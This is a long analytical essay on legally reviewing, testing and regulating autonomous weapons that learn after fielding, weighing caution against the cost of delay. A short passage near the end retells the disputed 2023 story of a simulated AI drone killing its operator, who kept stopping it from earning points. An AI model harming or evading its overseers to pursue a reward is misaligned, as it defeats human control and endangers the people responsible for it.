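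Learning can move the weapon away from whatever standard the lawyers choose. In an earlier example, learning lowered a drone's threshold for attacking from 90% to about 82%. Lawyers who had accepted 90% would have approved a threshold the drone no longer used.

### How far ahead a review must look

The purpose of a legal review is to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield. Before the army fields a learning weapon, lawyers could feasibly examine everything it might ever do only if it can learn very little. They would have to anticipate every situation that could change the weapon, including those staged by an enemy, and decide whether each resulting behaviour was lawful.

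The usual alternative is to review the weapon again at intervals during its service. But if lawyers examine only what it has already learned, the weapon may have been attacking in unreviewed ways for weeks before each review. Each review therefore has to cover both the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could plausibly learn before the next one.

Let R(T) be the set of behaviours that the weapon could reach within T days, including its present ones, and let L be the set that lawyers accept as lawful for its intended use. An interval of T days between reviews is acceptable only if

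R(T) ⊆ L

which means that every behaviour in R(T) is also in L. A longer interval gives the weapon time to reach more behaviours, so at some point the interval becomes too long. An army can therefore review more often or limit what the weapon learns.

When it left the factory, the drone from the wooded hills would attack only if it could see at least 50% of a vehicle's hull. Suppose lawyers would accept any limit of 40% or higher, and a review takes 14 days, during which the drone keeps flying and learning.

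| Most the limit can fall in one night | Nights until it could reach 40% | Latest start for the next review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 50 | Night 36 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 20 | Night 6 |
| 1 percentage point | 10 | Too fast for any schedule |
| Any amount | 1 | Too fast for any schedule |

The toy version of the drone belongs in the bottom row because it began attacking empty bushes after a single update. More frequent reviews would not have prevented that. If engineers had set a 40% floor that learning could not lower, the drone could not have left the approved range in this respect, however long the interval between reviews. Lawyers would still have to review it when its surroundings or targets changed.

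Reviewers also have to put a number on "plausibly". Suppose each drone has a 0.1% chance each night of learning something outside the approved range. One drone could fly for 51 nights before its cumulative chance of doing so reached 5%. With 100 drones learning separately, the chance that at least one does so is 9.5% on the first night. Article 36 doesn't specify how sure reviewers must be, so two careful states could set very different intervals for the same weapon.

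### Optimising a skill or acquiring a new behaviour

A weapon that learns every night would go through far more changes than lawyers could review, so they would need a way to identify the important ones. They could distinguish optimisation, in which the weapon gets better at achieving a fixed goal, from new behaviour. If a gun learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, its target is still the same, and few lawyers would want to review the gun again for that.

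The distinction protects people only if optimisation also excludes any improvement that raises the risk of unlawful harm, even when the weapon's goal stays the same. Suppose lawyers approved a weapon on the understanding that it would not fire with civilians less than 50 metres from the target. It then learns that it destroys more targets if it also fires when civilians are 30 metres away. Its goal is still to find and shoot targets, but under this definition it needs a new review before it fires at the shorter distance.

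Whether the risk has risen depends on whether lawyers measure it per shot or per month. Suppose the weapon has also become more accurate, so that the standard deviation of its aiming error has fallen from 20 metres to 10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a shot landing at least 50 metres off in the civilians' direction was about 0.6%, and the chance of one landing at least 30 metres off in that direction is now about 0.13%. Each shot is less likely to reach the civilians, even though they are closer to the target. But if the weapon now takes 200 such shots a month instead of 20, the expected number that reach civilians rises from 0.12 to 0.27 a month.

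The weapon needs a new review if the test is distance or total harm, but not if it is the risk of each shot. The rule against excessive civilian harm applies to each attack separately, which favours measuring the risk of each shot. Lawyers who approve a weapon for a year of use still have good reason to consider the total harm.

Risk is also hard to measure, since testing even one version can take thousands of trials. Lawyers would have to rely on simpler limits that engineers can check, such as a minimum distance from people, a minimum share of the hull that must be visible, and a set of recorded scenes in which the weapon must hold fire. They could treat any change that stays within all of these limits as optimisation. Engineers could then measure whether a change qualifies, but a harmful change could still pass if nobody had thought to write a limit for it.

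Engineers could also program the weapon to report when it has learned something that may need a review. But such reports can't replace outside checks. The toy drone's training data, for example, contained nothing to show that attacking bushes was a mistake.

### When national rules require another review

Published national rules mostly require a new review when a weapon changes. Australia requires one for "adaptations and modifications of existing weapons", and Britain for any change in a system's use or capability, according to Kwik. Neither wording requires that a person make the change, so both could cover changes caused by learning. Read literally, the British rule might require a review after every night in which learning made a drone slightly more or less capable.

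At the September talks, Britain proposed a narrower test for an international text. A state would review a modified weapon if the change had a "material impact" on how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate explained that materiality is a more familiar standard in legal review. Under this test, a drone that learned to save its battery by flying lower would not need a review unless the lower view changed which vehicles it attacked. Someone would have to test for that before deciding to skip the review. The American directive has a similar gap, because it requires a new senior review for "substantial" changes and someone would first have to test whether a change was substantial.

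Lawyers also know when to review an ordinary modification, because engineers plan it and someone pays for it. When a weapon's parameters change slightly every night, it is unclear when the duty to review begins. Kwik considers some of the alarm about this overstated, since altering individual parameters doesn't fundamentally change how an algorithm behaves. That supports requiring a review when the weapon's behaviour changes rather than whenever its parameters do.

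Belgium also requires its forces to submit a weapon for evaluation again if relevant new information becomes available after the review, even if the weapon has not changed.

### Iterative Assessment

Kwik builds a framework, called Iterative Assessment, around that kind of new information. He imagines a month-long operation in which autonomous drones kill several civilians because the software misreads a pattern in the region's traditional clothing. The error occurs only when the drone sees the pattern from a particular angle. Testers had included regional clothing in their trials but not that angle. Neither the drones nor the region has changed, so most rules on modified weapons would not require another review. But the army now knows about a flaw that it didn't know about when it approved the drones.

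Under Iterative Review, the first part of the framework, every legal approval is provisional. Lawyers keep collecting evidence after the army adopts the weapon, without waiting for complaints, and can revise the approval at once. In the clothing example, they might ban the drones from regions where people wear such patterns, but they would probably not declare them unlawful everywhere.

Kwik expects that process to take longer than the month-long operation, so the second part works inside military units. Commanders track harm to civilians and share reports with neighbouring units and their superiors. One platoon might dismiss its own incident as an accident, but commanders can see a pattern in the combined reports. They then have to act before they know the exact cause. They could stop using the drones, fly them only where surveillance finds no local civilians, or keep them for defence against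 counterattacks in areas without civilians. Kwik rejects flying them whenever nobody in view wears the distinctive clothing, because the commanders have not yet confirmed that clothing is the cause.

Many armies already collect reports after attacks, and NATO's targeting cycle ends with an assessment phase. Kwik proposes using those reports to decide whether a weapon's legal approval should change. He also wants them to cover civilian harm, because most assessments now focus on whether the attack achieved its military purpose.

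Kwik presents the framework as good practice, not a binding obligation. Article 36 refers to the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon, and it is hard to derive from those words a duty to keep reviewing the weapon after adoption. States outside the Protocol may have only a more limited duty under customary law. The framework would also need staff, communications and surveillance that poorer armies may lack and that any army might want for other tasks.

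One could answer the first point by treating a weapon that has learned new behaviour as a new weapon. The army would then in effect be adopting it again, and Article 36 would apply. States that review modified weapons already accept part of this reasoning. The argument is weaker for the drones in the clothing example, which haven't changed.

The framework rests partly on existing law, because commanders' duty to take precautions already requires them to respond once they know of a risk to civilians. Kwik acknowledges that a commander who never learned of the risk is much harder to blame. Commanders are therefore harder to hold responsible when their army doesn't look for mistakes, which is a good reason to make collecting reports compulsory.

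The framework suits fixed models and batch retraining best. If several platoons' drones run the same software, a fault found in one may be present in all of them. When each drone learns separately, an incident a month ago may have involved parameters that no drone still has, and the next drone may have a different fault. Incident reports would have to identify the version involved, and lawyers would often have to restrict how the drones learn as well as where they fly.

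### Banning weapons with unpredictable effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect victims of war, wants international limits as well as national reviews. In November 2026, it called for bans on weapons whose effects people cannot predict and on autonomous weapons that target people directly, according to the Emirati news report *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (Al Bayan, 2026). For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, area and operating time, and an effective way to deactivate them.

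The ICRC had already supported a draft containing a similar ban. A group of government experts wrote the draft under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit states from using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep all the elements of the latest draft and negotiate a binding treaty in 2027.

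This wording would not ban every weapon that learns, because it concerns the weapon's effects in particular circumstances. A drone that learned within fixed bounds might comply even if nobody could predict each decision. The same drone might be lawful over empty desert and unlawful over a town. A drone that learned without fixed bounds would be much harder to justify near civilians, because its users could not reliably limit what it might attack.

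Critics say stricter wording could require the impossible. On 3 September, Turkey's delegate said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for learning systems or any other complex system, including a human operator. Pakistan's delegate replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but that users must be able to predict a weapon's behaviour to anticipate its effects. Switzerland asked how an army could estimate civilian harm without such predictions, according to the United Nations transcript. France and Australia had supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently" the day before. Most of these delegations seemed closer to agreement than their speeches suggested, although no one proposed a way to measure "adequately".

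The United States, Russia and Israel object more broadly that existing law is enough to regulate these weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. On this view, a weapon whose effects nobody can limit is already unlawful, and the state that owns a weapon is best placed to find out whether its effects can be limited.

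A national reviewer has access to software and classified tests that an international body would probably never see. But that access helps only if states do the reviews, and few are known to do them. Secrecy also prevents other states from checking whether a reviewer has approved a weapon with loose limits on learning. Britain favours the voluntary exchange of review practices to build confidence. That could spread good methods, but a state with weak reviews could decline to take part. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

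### What the UN text says about learning and testing

Under the December 2025 draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through "real-time machine learning". The draft does not define mission parameters. If they mean only the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, the hills drone would comply even after it had learned to recognise tanks differently, because its orders could still be to attack tanks in one valley for two hours. The clause would restrict such learning only if the parameters also included the conditions for recognising a target.

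Some participants objected to the word "significantly", according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The clause apparently remained in some form after the final negotiations. Hours before the experts adopted their report, Turkey stated its interpretation of paragraph 36D on the record. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. A state could use that interpretation to defend a good deal of learning after a weapon is fielded.

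Under a separate clause in the December draft, states should review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon selects and attacks targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, wanted to remove "significant" so that states could not interpret the duty too loosely. In September, the United States said it could not accept the clause, and Russia called it redundant. Ukraine defended it as a safeguard against misuse. Brazil recalled an earlier American suggestion that the text refer instead to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used. That test could work well for weapons that keep learning. If a drone started to confuse farm lorries with army lorries, it could no longer lawfully attack on its own on roads that civilians use, so the change would call for a review.

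The wording on legal reviews in general changed from "should" in the December draft to "must" by September. But states had to conduct them only in accordance with their existing obligations. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated that the text created no new obligations.

The December draft called for realistic simulations of a weapon's use in operational environments, before deployment and, where applicable, throughout the weapon's life. It did not require a new test after a weapon had learned. In September, Mexico and Australia wanted to keep the word "realistic", while Britain preferred to require simulations only when necessary. Researchers from Utrecht University proposed tests in "representative and anticipated" environments, because a state could otherwise test in conditions unlike those of actual use. They also suggested that states keep operational logs good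 enough to reconstruct what a weapon did. For a weapon that learns, such logs would be more useful than another general call for testing, because investigators would need to know which version of the weapon carried out an attack.

The experts adopted their report by consensus only after further cuts. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It also omits earlier references to design and development, when engineers decide whether a weapon can learn. Human Rights Watch attributes the weaker text to demands from certain states, including Russia and the United States. The report still requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law of war.

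On 21 November, the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 states had supported negotiations on binding rules, but the treaty's members decide by consensus, so the states opposed could block them. The members will write the text in 2027 and 2028 and settle its legal status only afterwards. They have not agreed in advance to ban any category of autonomous weapon. Until they finish, an army that fields a learning weapon must decide for itself how much the weapon may change before its lawyers review it again.

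## The case for caution and the cost of delay

If an army fields a learning weapon too early, the weapon may kill people through a fault that another month of testing would have exposed. But during that extra month, soldiers or the civilians they are defending may die because they lack the weapon's protection. More testing reduces the first risk and increases the second, so the two sides of this argument disagree mainly about when to stop testing.

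### Why err towards too much testing

Fielding a weapon now and waiting differ in what the army can still do afterwards. If the army waits a month to field a drone, it can field it then, knowing more about it. If it fields the drone now and discovers in a month that the drone attacks buses, it can ground the drone but can't undo the attacks. The usual first argument for caution, that nobody can undo a death, settles little by itself because soldiers may also die waiting for a better weapon.

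One fault can also repeat across a fleet. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) describes six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed as they crossed the international date line in February 2007. The pilots lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications, but they got home, and engineers soon fixed the code. All six failed together because they ran the same program and encountered the same date change. If drones pool what they learn, a bad lesson could reach the whole fleet within a day.

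An enemy can make a rare fault common. Suppose a drone ignores any tank with a white sheet over its turret. It would meet such a tank by chance perhaps once a year, but an enemy who discovers the fault can put sheets over all its tanks. Wood, an ethicist at Ghent University who is otherwise impatient with alarm about autonomous weapons, accepts that testing is never really complete because adversaries keep looking for weaknesses.

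Responsibility is also hard to assign after a wrongful attack. The error may have started with the commander who chose the area, the operator who trusted the drone, the engineers who designed its learning, or the company that supplied one component. A test record shows what each of them could have known beforehand, though it doesn't settle who is to blame. If the army skipped the tests, they can all say that nobody knew the drone might make such an error.

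### Just preparation for war

Just war theory usually concerns when a state may go to war and how it may fight. In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan apply a branch of the theory called jus ante bellum, which concerns how a state prepares for war. Preparation is just if it makes a state less likely to start an unjust war or to fight by unjust means. On this view, a state that fields a badly tested weapon has arguably already done wrong, even if the weapon never hits a civilian.

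One argument for caution begins with complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, such as nuclear power plants. These systems have "normal accidents", failures caused by the way their parts interact. AI weapons have the same structure and further problems. Testers can't reproduce a war in advance, so the training data never fully match the conditions of use. The weapon's behaviour is hard to predict in conditions the data didn't cover, and its operator may not realise when it is in them. Another state may also mistake an accidental attack for a deliberate one and retaliate, which could kill far more people than the accident did.

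Davidovic and Regan conclude that states must test such weapons rigorously before deployment and keep testing them "cradle to grave". If a weapon learns in service, each updated model may effectively be a new weapon. They want rules, written in advance, on how much change requires new tests and which parts of the test programme testers must then repeat, but they don't propose a threshold.

Learning also affects trust. Davidovic and Regan draw on Heather Roff and David Danks, who observe that people trust a colleague in unfamiliar situations because they have come to know the colleague's values. The more a weapon adapts, the harder it is for its human team to know it in this way. After flying with a drone for a year, a crew may therefore trust it more, even though its adaptation has given them less reason to.

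Davidovic and Regan accept that states may develop AI weapons, partly because the weapons might reduce civilian casualties. They favour fielding in stages rather than testing forever, and they allow that testers may have to accept some risk of failure and concentrate on weapons that fail without doing harm. But their principle requires a state to keep testing "rigorously", and they don't specify how much testing is enough or how many deaths from delay the state should accept.

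Davidovic and Regan also argue that a state expecting its rivals to have AI weapons soon has a reason to cut its own tests short, and that its rivals then have the same reason. They therefore advise governments not to talk publicly of an AI arms race.

### The case for speed

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth often talks of a race. In his covering letter to the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), he notes that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, and that America's adversaries make millions of them annually while US units lack the small lethal drones they need. He writes that "drone technology is advancing so rapidly, our major risk is risk-avoidance," and tells senior officers to overcome the bureaucracy's "instinctive risk-aversion."

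The attached orders give safety boards 30 days to answer requests to arm small drones. Units should be able to update software within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a quick approval from their commanders. Data logged each day should feed "nightly model retraining". The department will rate contracting officers and programme executives by their speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness.

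Nightly retraining is batch retraining at almost the pace of learning in service. A cybersecurity check can show that nobody has tampered with the new model, but not that the model still recognises an ambulance. The memorandum specifies no test of target recognition between the retraining and the update, although Directive 3000.09 still requires tests of changes to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The memorandum is more cautious about tests by the colonels and other commanders to whom it gives new powers, who may test autonomous small drones only if the drones are non-lethal and the setting is controlled.

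Three more memoranda followed on 9 January 2026, and Hegseth gave a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy for military AI, he told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He also listed test and evaluation among the barriers the department now regards as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

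Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the forces adopt technology rather than by how reliable it is. The objection is fair, because that measure rises just as much when a unit adopts a bad weapon. Hegseth's comparison of the two risks could still be right for some systems, such as software that schedules lorry repairs, which can be wrong fairly often and still be worth having this year. It is much harder to accept for a drone that attacks on its own near civilians.

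The case for speed is most persuasive for defences against drones. Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone defences on 28 September 2026, while unauthorised drones were flying over American bases. In it, he told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not hold up protection against drones. A corrected copy dated 5 November has officials record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

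According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. But the policy allows interim approvals only where testing supports a low or manageable risk, and it does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members, according to the official release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

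However, an official who refuses a request must document the reason and send it to the counter-drone task force, while the release mentions no similar requirement for approvals. Lawyers generally get 10 days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information. That may be enough for a gun with fixed software, but it is very little time to work out how a weapon could change as it learns.

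### Officials who are too careful

Hegseth has a point about bureaucracies. An official may face an inquiry for approving a weapon that kills civilians, but probably not for sending it back for another year of tests, because nobody can name the soldiers it would have saved. Some tests therefore protect the official more than anyone else. Recording the risk of inaction is a sensible remedy because it documents the less visible deaths that delay may cause.

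Rating people by speed of delivery can create the opposite bias. A programme executive who discovers a fault in the last week of testing has to choose between reporting it and delivering on time.

Public alarm can also hide faults. In June 2023, newspapers reported that an AI drone in a US Air Force simulation had "killed" its operator, who kept stopping it from earning points. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation, and the colonel who told the story said he had meant a thought experiment. Critics kept citing the story as a reason to regulate autonomous weapons. Wood replies that such a simulation would have been a successful test, because it would have found a dangerous fault before anyone got hurt.

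Wood argues that if every failed test brings calls to cancel the weapon, developers will show fewer failures without building better weapons. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, could have responded to such pressure by keeping the aircraft away from the International Date Line until a war sent them across it. But Wood's argument supports tolerating failures during tests, not fielding weapons earlier. A developer who can report failures without losing the contract has a good reason to test harder.

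### Combat as the test

The Pentagon also plans to learn from combat. Project Agincourt, which is preparing a command for autonomous warfare, will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat to see which ones to expand rapidly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." MeriTalk notes that the letter gives no start date for operational testing. The leaders also promised care, writing that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", as quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

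Combat has conditions that a test range lacks, above all an enemy who is trying to win. Davidovic and Regan also prefer data from actual conditions when the risks of deployment are especially high. But wrongful attacks are hard to count in combat. Suppose an army is choosing between two drones for a large order. In every 100 missions, drone A makes 80 right attacks and 5 wrongful ones, while drone B makes 75 right attacks and 1 wrongful one. If investigators uncover only one wrongful attack in five, A's record will show 80 right attacks and 1 wrongful one, and B's will show 75 right attacks and probably no wrongful ones. The army might well choose A. Over 10,000 missions, A would make 500 more right attacks than B, but also 400 more wrongful ones, most of which investigators would not uncover.

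If the drones learn in service, the winner of the competition may also have changed by the time the army places its order.

### An untested weapon and the one it replaces

Supporters of speed can add that an untested weapon may still be safer than the weapon in use now. Davidovic and Regan want testers to compare an AI weapon with the available alternatives instead of judging it in isolation, though they don't defend fielding untested weapons.

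Suppose an army's artillery kills 10 civilians in every 100 attacks. Its experts think a new drone has an 80% chance of being sound, in which case it would kill 2, and a 20% chance of a hidden flaw, in which case it would kill 30. The average is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6

so the army can expect to save 2.4 civilians per 100 attacks by switching today, without any tests.

Testing could do better still. If a test reveals which kind of drone the army has, the army can keep its artillery whenever the drone is flawed, and the average falls to

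0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6

Suppose this test delays the drone by 100 attacks. The delay leads to 2.4 more deaths, but what the army learns prevents 4 deaths in every 100 attacks from then on. The test is worth running if the army expects to make more than 60 attacks afterwards and would not otherwise discover the flaw. If a drone is safer on average than the old weapon, that is a good reason to field it at once in a short emergency, but a weaker reason in a long war.

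The comparison also depends on the army making the same number of attacks with either weapon. If the drones are so cheap and convenient that it attacks three times as often, they will kill about 23 civilians for every 10 that the artillery would have killed. If the drone learns, the average number of civilians it kills per attack can change after the switch, while the artillery's average stays roughly the same.

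### When to stop testing

How long to test a weapon can depend on both the deaths a flaw would cause and the deaths that delay would cause. Suppose a drone has a 20% chance of having a flaw that would kill 100 people. If the flaw exists, a month of testing has a 30% chance of finding it, and engineers can then fix it immediately. Each month of delay leads to 4 deaths because soldiers have to manage without the drone.

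The first month of testing saves an average of 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 lives, which is more than the 4 it costs. If testers find nothing, the flaw has become less likely. When p is the chance of a flaw before the month and d is the chance that a month of testing finds it, the chance after a clean month is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

After one clean month, this is 0.14 / 0.94, or 14.9%.

| Month | Chance of a flaw at the start | Lives the month's testing saves | Lives the delay costs |
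|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 14.9% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 10.9% | 3.3 | 4 |

The army should therefore field the drone after two months of testing without a problem, even though there would still be an 11% chance that it has a flaw that could kill 100 people. Many officials would refuse to approve this, but a third month of testing would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

Fielding the drone immediately leads to 20 deaths on average. Testing for up to two months reduces the average to 17.6, including deaths caused by the delay. Requiring a full year of clean tests would raise it to about 41, twice as many as with no testing. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

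| Deaths the flaw would cause | Deaths per month of delay | Clean months of testing before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | 6 |
| 100 | 7 | 0 |
| 25 | 4 | 0 |

The last row could describe the same flaw in a unit that watches its drones closely and grounds them after 25 deaths instead of 100.

The calculation so far assumes that the drone stays the same after the tests. A drone that keeps learning can acquire new flaws, so the calculation has to be redone. Suppose each month of learning in service has a 5% chance of adding an equally deadly flaw that the drone's service record doesn't reveal. After one month, the chance of a flaw rises from 10.9% to 15.4%. Another month of testing would then save 4.6 lives, so it is worth the delay again.

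If testers have to ground the drone to test it, a month of testing that finds no flaw lowers the chance that it has one to 11.3%, and the next month of learning raises that chance to 15.7%. Under this rule, the drone would fly every other month for as long as it is in service. If limits on learning cut the monthly chance of a new flaw to 1%, it could fly for three or four months between tests. Testers could also work on a copy while the drone keeps flying. This avoids the deaths caused by delay, so even a test that is unlikely to find a flaw is worth running. However, a flawed drone would keep attacking until testers found the flaw.

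Nobody knows these numbers for a real drone. Writing down guesses is useful because it lets two officials who disagree about a test find out whether their disagreement is over the flaw, the test itself or the harm from waiting.

### Torpedoes, Patriots and armoured vehicles

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had never tested with a live warhead. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the navy didn't want to destroy any. In combat, the torpedoes ran about 10 feet too deep. Their magnetic exploders often went off early, and their contact exploders often didn't go off at all. A few torpedoes circled back towards the submarine that had fired them.

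Crews had fired about 800 torpedoes in combat by June 1942, when Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood ordered a test in Western Australia. A submarine fired a torpedo set to run at 10 feet, and it cut through a net at 25 feet. Two more shots the next day confirmed that the torpedoes ran too deep. The bureau responsible for the torpedo conceded this on 1 August, but the other problems lasted until November 1943 because each fault helped to hide the rest. For instance, crews couldn't clearly see that the contact exploder was faulty until they had switched off the magnetic one.

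Three test shots settled a question that 800 combat shots had left open, which is a warning for anyone who plans to use combat as the test. The problem was worse early in the war because torpedoes were scarce and commanders didn't want to use them on trials. But more months of the same peacetime tests would not have helped. The navy had had plenty of time since beginning the design in 1931, but it tested with practice warheads that were lighter than real ones and a depth recorder that had the same error as the torpedo's depth control. People close to the fighting finally produced the evidence that exposed the fault, as Project Agincourt's leaders would expect.

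The Patriot air-defence system's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows both the danger of fielding a weapon and the danger of going without it. Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down an American and a British jet, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. So 2 of the 11 aircraft and missiles they shot down were friendly. In another incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American jet, which then bombed the Patriot's radar. The nine successes came from more than one version of the missile, and the newest accounted for only two of them, according to the Arms Control Association.

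Human checks did not catch the machine's errors. On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its headquarters, which also labelled the jet's path as a missile track, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. A British inquiry into the other shootdown, of a British jet, found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet.

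The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance. Its panel found that the system had too much autonomy, according to SpaceNews. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the panel also called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. More tests would have confirmed a known fault, but testing saves lives only if someone then funds the repair.

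Yet the board considered the Patriot a "substantial success", according to MIT Technology Review. Keeping it out of the war would have spared three aircrew but let nine missiles through, and nobody knows how many people those missiles would have killed. Commanders made a correction during the campaign by barring crews from using the fully automatic modes after the second shootdown, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

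The best-known American case for speed is that of the mine-resistant vehicles known as MRAPs. In 2007, roadside bombs were killing soldiers in Iraq, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's most urgent purchase. The department bought several designs at once and kept testing while troops were already driving the first ones. Officials later credited the vehicles with saving thousands of lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan disputed this, finding that MRAPs prevented no more deaths than cheaper vehicles with medium armour.

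Even if the officials' figures are right, rushing armoured vehicles into service was easy to justify. The vehicles they replaced were plainly inadequate, and armoured vehicles don't choose targets or change after delivery. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of lives saved by fielding an autonomous weapon early.

### Where the two sides part

Davidovic and Regan fear that an accident could start or widen a war, while Hegseth fears that American troops will meet a better-armed enemy. Either catastrophe could outweigh every other consideration, and neither side estimates how likely its own is. The right point to stop testing is also unlikely to be the same for every weapon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators in May 2026 that autonomous systems will carry different levels of risk and that policy has to account for them, according to Military Times. A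 gun that defends a ship in open sea should not have the same stopping point as a drone that searches for targets along civilian roads.

Delay and wrongful attacks mostly kill different people. Delay mainly kills an army's own soldiers and the civilians they protect. Wrongful attacks can kill friendly forces, as the Patriot did, but many of the victims are likely to be civilians in another country, who have no say in the test schedule. In the stopping example, the first month of testing saves 6 lives and loses 4. If the flaw would kill only foreign civilians, and officials count each of them as half a soldier, the 6 lives saved count as 3. That is fewer than the 4 lost, so by this weighting officials should skip the tests. Few officials would state that weighting openly, but they can reach the same decision by leaving civilian deaths out of their records.

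The 2025 drone memorandum relies on correcting faults in use, and calls for front-line troops to be able to modify their drones within 24 hours. That works for faults that troops notice. A unit will quickly fix a drone that keeps crashing, but may never find out that a drone is attacking the wrong lorries beyond the horizon. The torpedo crews needed nearly two years to sort out even faults that they had every reason to report. Learning makes correction harder, because a drone can relearn a fault after engineers have removed it. Supporters of speed therefore have a better case when the worst faults are obvious and the army can quickly restore a tested version.

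Testing these weapons in the field also raises an objection about consent. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, and soldiers at least know that they are using new equipment, but villagers near a target have agreed to nothing. The law of war doesn't require their consent to a lawful attack with any weapon, tested or not, so lack of consent can't by itself rule out fielding a new drone. The objection does apply when an army exposes villagers to extra danger to learn something, for example by sending an unproven drone where it would otherwise have used a safer weapon.

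Medicine offers a partial answer. Doctors may usually assign patients to one of two treatments at random only if experts are unsure which is better. Similarly, an army could limit combat trials of a new drone to cases where it has good reason to think the drone is at least as safe for nearby civilians as the weapon it would otherwise use. For a fixed model, it could make that judgement once for each kind of mission and revise it as evidence came in. A weapon that learns in service takes in new data from every attack, so the trial lasts as long as the weapon keeps learning, and the army would have to keep showing that the weapon meets this standard.
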